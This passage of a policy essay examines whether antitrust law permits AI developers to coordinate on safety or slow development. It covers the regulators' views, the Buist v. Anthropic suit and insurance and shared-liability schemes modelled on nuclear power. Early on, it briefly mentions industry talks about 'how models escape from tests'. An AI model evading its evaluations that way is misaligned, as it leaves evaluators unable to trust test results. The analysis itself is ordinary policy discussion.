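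OpenAI disagreed. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said developers did not have to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting. Chris Lehane, the company's chief lobbyist, said OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that the three needed no waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express.

Both can be right, because they were discussing different activities. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the law allows a conversation about how models escape from tests. Amodei also wanted limits on how fast AI develops, and no established rule makes such an agreement legally safe. His word "conversations" is imprecise, because a waiver that let companies talk about slowing down would not necessarily let them agree to do it.

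Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October some AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Companies may lawfully lobby for this together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when its purpose is to hurt competitors.

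Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, had already shown that he distrusted the industry's motives. He said at Georgetown University, three days after Amodei's essay, that companies asking for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption were seeking "barriers to entry". He called this a personal opinion and said that President Trump would set policy. The other well-known enforcers were hardly more receptive, though according to Mondaq's account their reasons differed.

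| Official | Position |
|---|---|
| Andrew Ferguson, FTC chair | A request for regulation and an exemption together is suspicious |
| Stanley Woodward, who heads the DOJ's antitrust work | Existing law can accommodate safety work; any developer with a concern can have a meeting |
| Lina Khan, former FTC chair | Existing law already covers dangerous and defective products |
| Jonathan Kanter, former head of the DOJ's antitrust division | Legitimate safety work needs no exemption, and companies can make safe products without coordinating |

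Khan's and Kanter's answers don't fully address Amodei's problem, because a company that can make its own product safe without help still can't stop a rival from overtaking it in the meantime. Kanter might reply that protecting a company from being overtaken is what a cartel does. Woodward gave the most practical answer, citing the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a precedent. The DOJ was reportedly considering new guidance.

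Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, wrote that a few companies with common commercial interests should not write the rules for AI "behind an antitrust waiver". A shared body could harm a company like Cohere by setting tests that only a company with a large security team can afford, sharing warnings only among its members, or letting rivals decide whether Cohere's model may be sold. The Frontier Model Forum already admits only companies that can show they work at frontier scale. Cohere could sue over unfair exclusion under existing antitrust law, so a broad exemption would remove one of its main protections.

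Others doubted that the request was sincere. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller was milder, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. That seems right for most of the kinds of work INPO does, but it does little to address the concern that the pace of AI development is itself the danger.

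### Buist v. Anthropic

The subscribers' suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, tests how close public talk can come to an illegal agreement. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed it in federal court in northern California on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They want to represent every individual in the United States who has bought a subscription since the day of the essay. They say a slower race will give them worse products for their money.

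The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*), which is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

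They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence against the companies. They argue that Amodei asked for one because he knew coordination was legally risky, and that OpenAI's decision to proceed without one proves intent. If courts accept this, executives will have a reason to stop asking publicly what the law allows. Asking the DOJ confidentially would be safer for them, but everyone else would learn less.

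The plaintiffs' case is weak on whether the developers made an agreement. To get past an early motion to dismiss, they need to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and rivals can praise the same idea without agreeing to anything. Altman's only specific promise was to admit evaluators, and none of the executives publicly named a limit on training or a release date.

Publicity doesn't make an agreement legal, however. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with investors to set out terms on which its only rival could end a price war. The private talks that Lehane mentioned may matter more than the essay. If the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand documents, they will want to know what the companies discussed in those weeks.

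Since September, OpenAI has withheld a model and Anthropic has delayed a training run, but each acted alone and had its own reason to wait. Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in a US collusion lawsuit against AI companies don't object to delays that each company chooses for itself. They want damages and an injunction against joint limits on the pace of development, computing power, training or release dates.

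Even a weak suit can frighten developers because the damages could be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a court finds that a joint slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5 percent less. Their losses would be $0.6 billion a year, which the court would triple to $1.8 billion. In the original worked example, an agreement to be careful is worth $1.5 billion a year to the five developers together, so the damages would exceed the gain. If the developers had to pay only for actual losses, as they would for a research venture they had notified the government about, they would keep $0.9 billion of the gain.

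The court had not ruled on any of this by mid-November. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 27 October that the plaintiffs opposed an attempt by SpaceX's AI business to leave the main case and take the claims against it to arbitration. The judge refused to separate the company from the other defendants, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). That ruling does not decide whether the companies made an agreement.

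In a separate suit, four nonprofits want a court to impose the slowdown. They sued in a California state court on 12 November to stop five companies, including all four defendants in *Buist*, from developing or releasing new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. A company that stops because a judge orders it to has made no agreement with its rivals, so both suits could succeed.

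### Guidance and bills since September

Antitrust experts mostly oppose a formal exemption. The US Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for business, asked a panel of them whether an agreement to slow AI needs special protection. The most common answer in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, was that Congress should not create an exemption but that the DOJ and FTC should explain what they will allow. The Chamber chose the experts and quoted them anonymously, so the result is a rough guide to professional opinion.

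One respondent thought a standard-setting organisation could handle safety under current law. Another warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. A third cited the engineers' case and objected to letting officials trade competition for safety at all. This respondent argued that antitrust agencies have no expertise in that choice and might then have to weigh every other social goal, but still wanted guidance, since agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Guidance from the DOJ and FTC would not stop suits like *Buist*, though judges might find it persuasive.

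Senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill before the experts gave their answers. Gold (2026) reported the attempt in mid-September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) found it still unclear what they would do about AI in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Some incoming committee leaders were already resisting a special panel on AI because they wanted to keep the subject for their own committees.

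Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would avoid much of the antitrust problem. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require large developers to test their models, report serious incidents to the Department of Commerce and submit to regular review by registered outside evaluators. The department could also ask a judge to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Companies could meet these requirements without making agreements with each other, so they would not need an antitrust waiver to comply.

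According to Baker Botts, the framework behind the bill covers only developers that build very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research. That partly answers the charge that Anthropic wants rules to burden small competitors. The bill would not settle who writes the tests.

Under the law as it stood in December, developers could set up most of what INPO had in its first years, including its fault reports, common measures, inspections and confidential ratings. Adding a joint limit on the pace of development would be legally risky unless the government authorised it. Developers also can't know in advance how severely they may punish a member that ignores the inspectors. INPO could leave severe penalties to a regulator and an insurer, but AI developers have no equivalent of either.

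## Whether insurance and liability could tie developers together

If a nuclear accident in the United States does enough damage, every reactor owner in the country must help pay the victims, up to about $166 million for each reactor it runs. The law therefore makes reactor owners hostages to one another, and their mutual insurer also ties them together by contract. AI developers have no comparable ties, though two proposals would create them.

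Nuclear history suggests that shared liability alone doesn't lead companies to inspect one another. Utilities already owed each other payments of this kind before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but they began inspecting one another only after it.

### What reactor owners owe after someone else's accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what nuclear companies can owe the public after an accident and ensures that money is available to pay it. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes two layers of cover. For each site, the owner buys $500 million of liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. If the damage exceeds that, all the owners share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. They can owe another 5 percent, or $7.9 million per reactor, if a court finds that claims may exceed both layers. With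 95 reactors covered, the shared layer totals about $15 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides whether to provide more.

Congress added the shared layer in 1975. Its payments are called retrospective premiums because reactor owners pay them only after an accident. A company with 20 reactors could owe $3.3 billion for an accident at another company's plant. A good safety record would not reduce the bill, since the maximum is the same for every reactor.

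Price-Anderson covers harm to the public but not the cost of cleaning up the plant. After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that owners might be unable to pay for the cleanup, so it now requires at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance at each site. The only seller is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the mutual insurer that the utilities set up after the accident. According to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), NEIL provides essentially all the property insurance for American nuclear utilities.

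Members of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) pay premiums in advance and may have to pay again. NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) for the two-reactor South Texas Project set an annual premium of $4.785 million and a retrospective premium of ten times that, $47.85 million, which NEIL could charge if members' losses exhausted its funds.

NEIL insures only members of INPO, and uses INPO's inspections to decide whom to cover and what to charge. Losing cover is probably a much stronger threat than a higher price. The two South Texas reactors can produce about 2,600 megawatts, so at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour they bring in about $2.5 million a day. The whole premium was about two days' sales, and the owner could have afforded to pay double. But without the policy, the plant would have been breaking an NRC rule, so NEIL's power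 over its members depends partly on the regulator.

### Why the shared bill did not lead to inspections

The standard policy for retrospective premiums, in the eCFR's *§ 140.109 Appendix I*, took effect on 1 August 1977, less than two months before the near-accident at Davis-Besse and twenty months before Three Mile Island. The policy gave other owners a financial stake in preventing a repeat of Davis-Besse, but still nobody made sure they received an effective warning.

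Owners had little at stake under Price-Anderson. In 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor, and only if damages exceeded the $140 million that insurers then covered. Claims and legal costs from Three Mile Island eventually came to about $71 million, so the other owners paid nothing under the act for the accident that convinced them they were hostages. The accident hurt them by lowering their share prices, raising their borrowing costs and leading the NRC to pause licensing.

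A large bill can also have little influence if it is unlikely to arrive. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that an American accident will trigger the full payment, the average cost to an owner is about $166,000 a year per reactor. The ordinary liability premium, which the owner must pay even if there is no accident, averages about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor.

Insurance paid in advance did not prevent Three Mile Island either. Owners already had liability cover from an investor-owned pool. Trout concedes that this supports the sceptics, though nobody can know how many accidents there would have been without the cover. He thinks the later record suggests that mutual insurers work better, because members who will pay for each other's losses watch each other more closely. He may be right, but the utilities acquired a mutual insurer, INPO's inspections and a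 stricter NRC at about the same time. The order of events suggests that the accident persuaded the utilities to inspect each other, and that insurance then made the inspections harder to ignore.

### The example with premiums

In the worked example, the precaution costs a developer $0.5 billion a year and saves it $0.2 billion on its own accidents. A larger shared loss changes neither figure, so the developer would still decline the precaution even if a new law made each of its rivals pay $5 billion to the victims of the developer's accidents.

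Charging careless members a higher premium works like a penalty, so the extra premium must exceed the same $0.3 billion a year, or $0.7 billion if careful developers also lose $0.4 billion in profit to their rivals. The table shows one developer's choice under several arrangements, in billions of dollars a year.

| Arrangement | What the precaution saves the developer | What it costs | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
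| No scheme | 0.2 | 0.5 | Declines |
| Each rival pays victims an extra $5 billion after an accident | 0.2 | 0.5 | Declines |
| Rivals pay $5 billion of the developer's own $20 billion loss | 0.15 | 0.5 | Declines |
| Careless members pay a premium $0.4 billion higher | 0.6 | 0.5 | Takes it |
| The same premium, but careful developers lose sales | 0.6 | 0.9 | Declines |

A developer becomes less careful when its rivals pay part of its own losses, an effect economists call moral hazard.

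A premium based only on expected claims might not differ enough between members. A careless developer has a 2 percent chance of an accident and a careful one has 1 percent, so each $1 billion of cover should cost the careless one $10 million a year more. A difference of $0.3 billion would require $30 billion of cover, and a difference of $0.7 billion would require $70 billion. Both exceed the roughly $20 billion that Trout considers the limit of commercial insurance. The cover would also have to be for harm that the developer would not otherwise have paid for. If it covered losses the developer already bears, the premium difference would replace the existing $0.2 billion saving rather than add to it.

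An insurer could instead refuse to cover a developer that skipped the precaution. This would work at any level of cover if the developer could not operate without insurance, which only a government can ensure.

### Trout's compulsory insurance

Trout wants governments to require a few frontier developers to insure against a short list of catastrophes. Each policy would provide about $2 billion or more in coverage and would have to include events that insurers usually exclude, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons. The insurer would need a high financial rating and could not be a "pure captive", an insurer that the developer owns and that covers nobody else.

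Ordinary insurers would probably not sell such a policy. Trout expects, from conversations with insurers, that a few would offer cover of several hundred million dollars for premiums of 6 to 10 percent of the sum insured, and that the market would fail for cover much above $500 million. He would use that failure to get developers to cooperate. They could form a mutual insurer like NEIL, which would borrow engineers from its members and return any surplus to them. If developers did not form one, the government could make insurers form a pool, which would charge more than the mutual.

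Leading developers could afford this insurance. At a premium of 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, about one day's revenue for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. But a premium that low is also easy to ignore. In the example, a careless developer would pay only $20 million a year more than a careful one for $2 billion of cover, a fifteenth of the difference needed to deter carelessness. The plan therefore depends mostly on the conditions the insurer imposes.

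Trout also expects premiums to put some of the cost of a future disaster into this year's accounts. The example leaves this effect out because its developers estimate risk correctly, but real managers may ignore a disaster that has never happened, or expect to have left the company before one does.

A mutual might also have more legal freedom to discipline its members than an ordinary industry body. A 1945 federal law exempts the business of insurance from much of antitrust law where states regulate that business. But the exemption does not cover boycotts, so a developer might still be able to sue if its rivals jointly refused to insure it.

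### Friedman's shared liability

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes making developers pay directly for each other's catastrophes. The developer at fault would pay as much as it could, and all the others would cover the rest. He takes the idea from state guaranty associations, which charge solvent insurers to pay the claims of one that has failed.

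Friedman expects developers facing such a bill to monitor each other, agree on safety practices and share tools for controlling their models. They might also set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done despite being competitors. He would write an antitrust exemption into the law to remove doubt about whether such agreements are legal.

This resembles Price-Anderson's shared layer, which did not lead to peer inspection before 1979. The comparison is a little unfair, because a possible $5 billion bill would get far more attention than a $5 million one. Even so, a shared bill alone wouldn't make a developer more careful.

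Friedman partly addresses this by charging riskier developers a larger share. In the example, if the other four developers are careful, there is about a 4 percent chance each year that one of them has an accident, so being careful would have to reduce a developer's share of the bill by $7.5 billion to be worth $0.3 billion a year. Most of the measures he suggests reflect size, such as computing power, number of parameters, and revenue, so a developer could reduce its share by shrinking but not by improving its safeguards. Friedman bases his proposal on the federal agency that insures bank deposits, but that agency's charges also reflect what examiners find inside the banks.

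To limit moral hazard, Friedman would normally make rivals pay only after the developer at fault had run out of money. He allows exceptions because bankruptcy could interrupt important safety work or let a less scrupulous company buy the developer's technology. In those cases, the developer might have to repay its rivals over time. He adds that moral hazard already exists, since a bankrupt developer leaves its victims to bear the remaining loss. His plan would shift that loss to competitors, who could press the developer to take fewer risks. To do so, they would need some way to see what it was doing and some means of stopping it.

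The plan would also make rich developers pay for poor ones. If a startup with $1 billion caused $50 billion of damage, its rivals would owe the remaining $49 billion. Google or Meta would then have good reason to inspect the startup, and even more reason to keep it out of the market.

### Liability has to come first

Neither plan works unless courts make developers pay for catastrophes, as Friedman says of his own plan. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argue that insurance alone probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause. A developer that expects to owe nothing has little reason to buy insurance or obey an insurer.

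California's main law on frontier AI requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards but does not focus on making them pay for harm, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. It also caps penalties at $1 million. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers also disclose too little about their testing and safeguards for outsiders to verify safety claims easily or assign blame.

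Strict liability would help, because a victim would not have to prove that the developer had been careless. American law already applies it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, and the law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* for treating frontier AI similarly. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a model bill for state legislatures that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm (Tsalidis, *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*).

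The choice between negligence and strict liability matters especially for a mutual insurer. When victims must prove negligence, courts often compare a developer's conduct with normal practice in its industry. A mutual that insured the whole industry could therefore limit its claims by keeping normal safety practices lax. Under strict liability, it would have to pay even if the developer had followed normal practice, so it would gain more from preventing accidents.

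### What AI insurance covers in late 2026

Insurers have been moving away from covering AI risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites an April report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS argues that insurers now regulate the use of AI by declining to cover it, because many businesses avoid activities they can't insure.

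The exclusions narrow coverage that had been fairly generous. In late 2025, according to Trout, brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI accidents seen so far. Insurance for professional mistakes might cover an agent's faulty code, and general liability insurance might cover an injury caused by a machine the agent controlled. Few of these policies mentioned AI, but American courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, an advantage that customers lose when a policy explicitly excludes AI.

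Specialist insurers such as Armilla AI and Testudo, and established companies including Munich Re, sell separate AI policies, but these cover small and medium-sized losses. Even before the new exclusions, standard policies excluded acts of war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so the biggest AI risks were largely uninsured.

### The warning from cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurance would make AI safer even if companies could buy it. Their 2025 paper, *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, describes how American officials once hoped that cyber insurers would discover which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that used them. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to expand the market. The market grew, but most insurers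 still set prices by a company's revenue and industry, so customers learned that better security would not make their insurance cheaper.

Cyber insurers relied on questionnaires because thorough inspections were expensive and required expertise that most insurers lacked. A company could honestly answer that it required a second proof of identity at login, yet have overlooked some old accounts that didn't require one. Past claims were a poor guide to future ones because attackers changed their methods, and a wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise. Some insurers also avoided collecting detailed incident reports, for fear that people suing their customers would obtain them. Similar reluctance would be a serious problem for an AI body that wanted developers to learn from each other's failures.

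Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still for insurers, since its record of accidents is short and goes out of date quickly. They want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests rather than wait for insurers.

However, Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers' caution in the 2010s with helping to make that second login check standard. Trout likewise replies that an insurer can require a precaution without knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk. He adds that even a crude premium based on size would discourage developers from deploying risky systems so widely.

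Trout also gives an example of insurers pricing a rare disaster well. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate was once every 20,000 years. A 1992 study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. The liability pool also employs nuclear engineers to inspect each site, and its plant ratings broadly agree with those of the NRC and INPO.

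But reactors change slowly, and insurers knew what kind of accident to fear. They were much worse at judging the risk of terrorism, which most American commercial policies covered at no extra charge until September 2001. A frontier model can be out of date within months, and the next one may be dangerous in a way nobody has considered.

The evidence from cyber insurance counts most against relying on ordinary insurers that sell thousands of AI policies. A mutual insurer with five or ten developers as members could afford to send engineers to each of them several times a year. It would still need access to the developers and agreed ways to judge their safeguards. Developers are only beginning to work out both with outside evaluators. Premiums can give developers a financial reason to act on an inspector's judgment, but they don't make that judgment more accurate.

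### Losses too large, and developers who stay out

A mutual with so few members can't spread a large loss widely. If five developers each have a 2 percent yearly chance of an accident, a fair premium for $2 billion of cover is $40 million each. The mutual would collect $200 million a year and need ten years to save enough for one full claim. If it could demand ten times the annual premium, as NEIL could from South Texas, it would raise $400 million from each member, or $2 billion in total. It couldn't cover two accidents close together, which are a real danger when members train their models in similar ways.

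Some losses would exceed any insurance pool. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States. Trout suggests that the government could insure the part of such losses that private insurers can't, and charge developers according to their risk. The charge would act as a tax on risk, but officials would have little more evidence than insurers do for setting the rate.

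Trout expects the largest companies to insure themselves through subsidiaries, known as captive insurers, if the law allows. Google's parent and Microsoft already own captives. A careless developer would lose nothing by paying a higher premium to its own subsidiary. If it stayed out of the mutual, fewer members would be left to share a loss, and they would still suffer if it had an accident. Trout's plan therefore depends on barring captives, but the companies with the most reason to oppose that rule are among the most powerful.

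Foreign developers are harder to include because they can train models without American insurance. Congress could make insurance a condition of selling AI services in the United States, which would bring in developers that want American customers but not one that releases an open-weight model for free.
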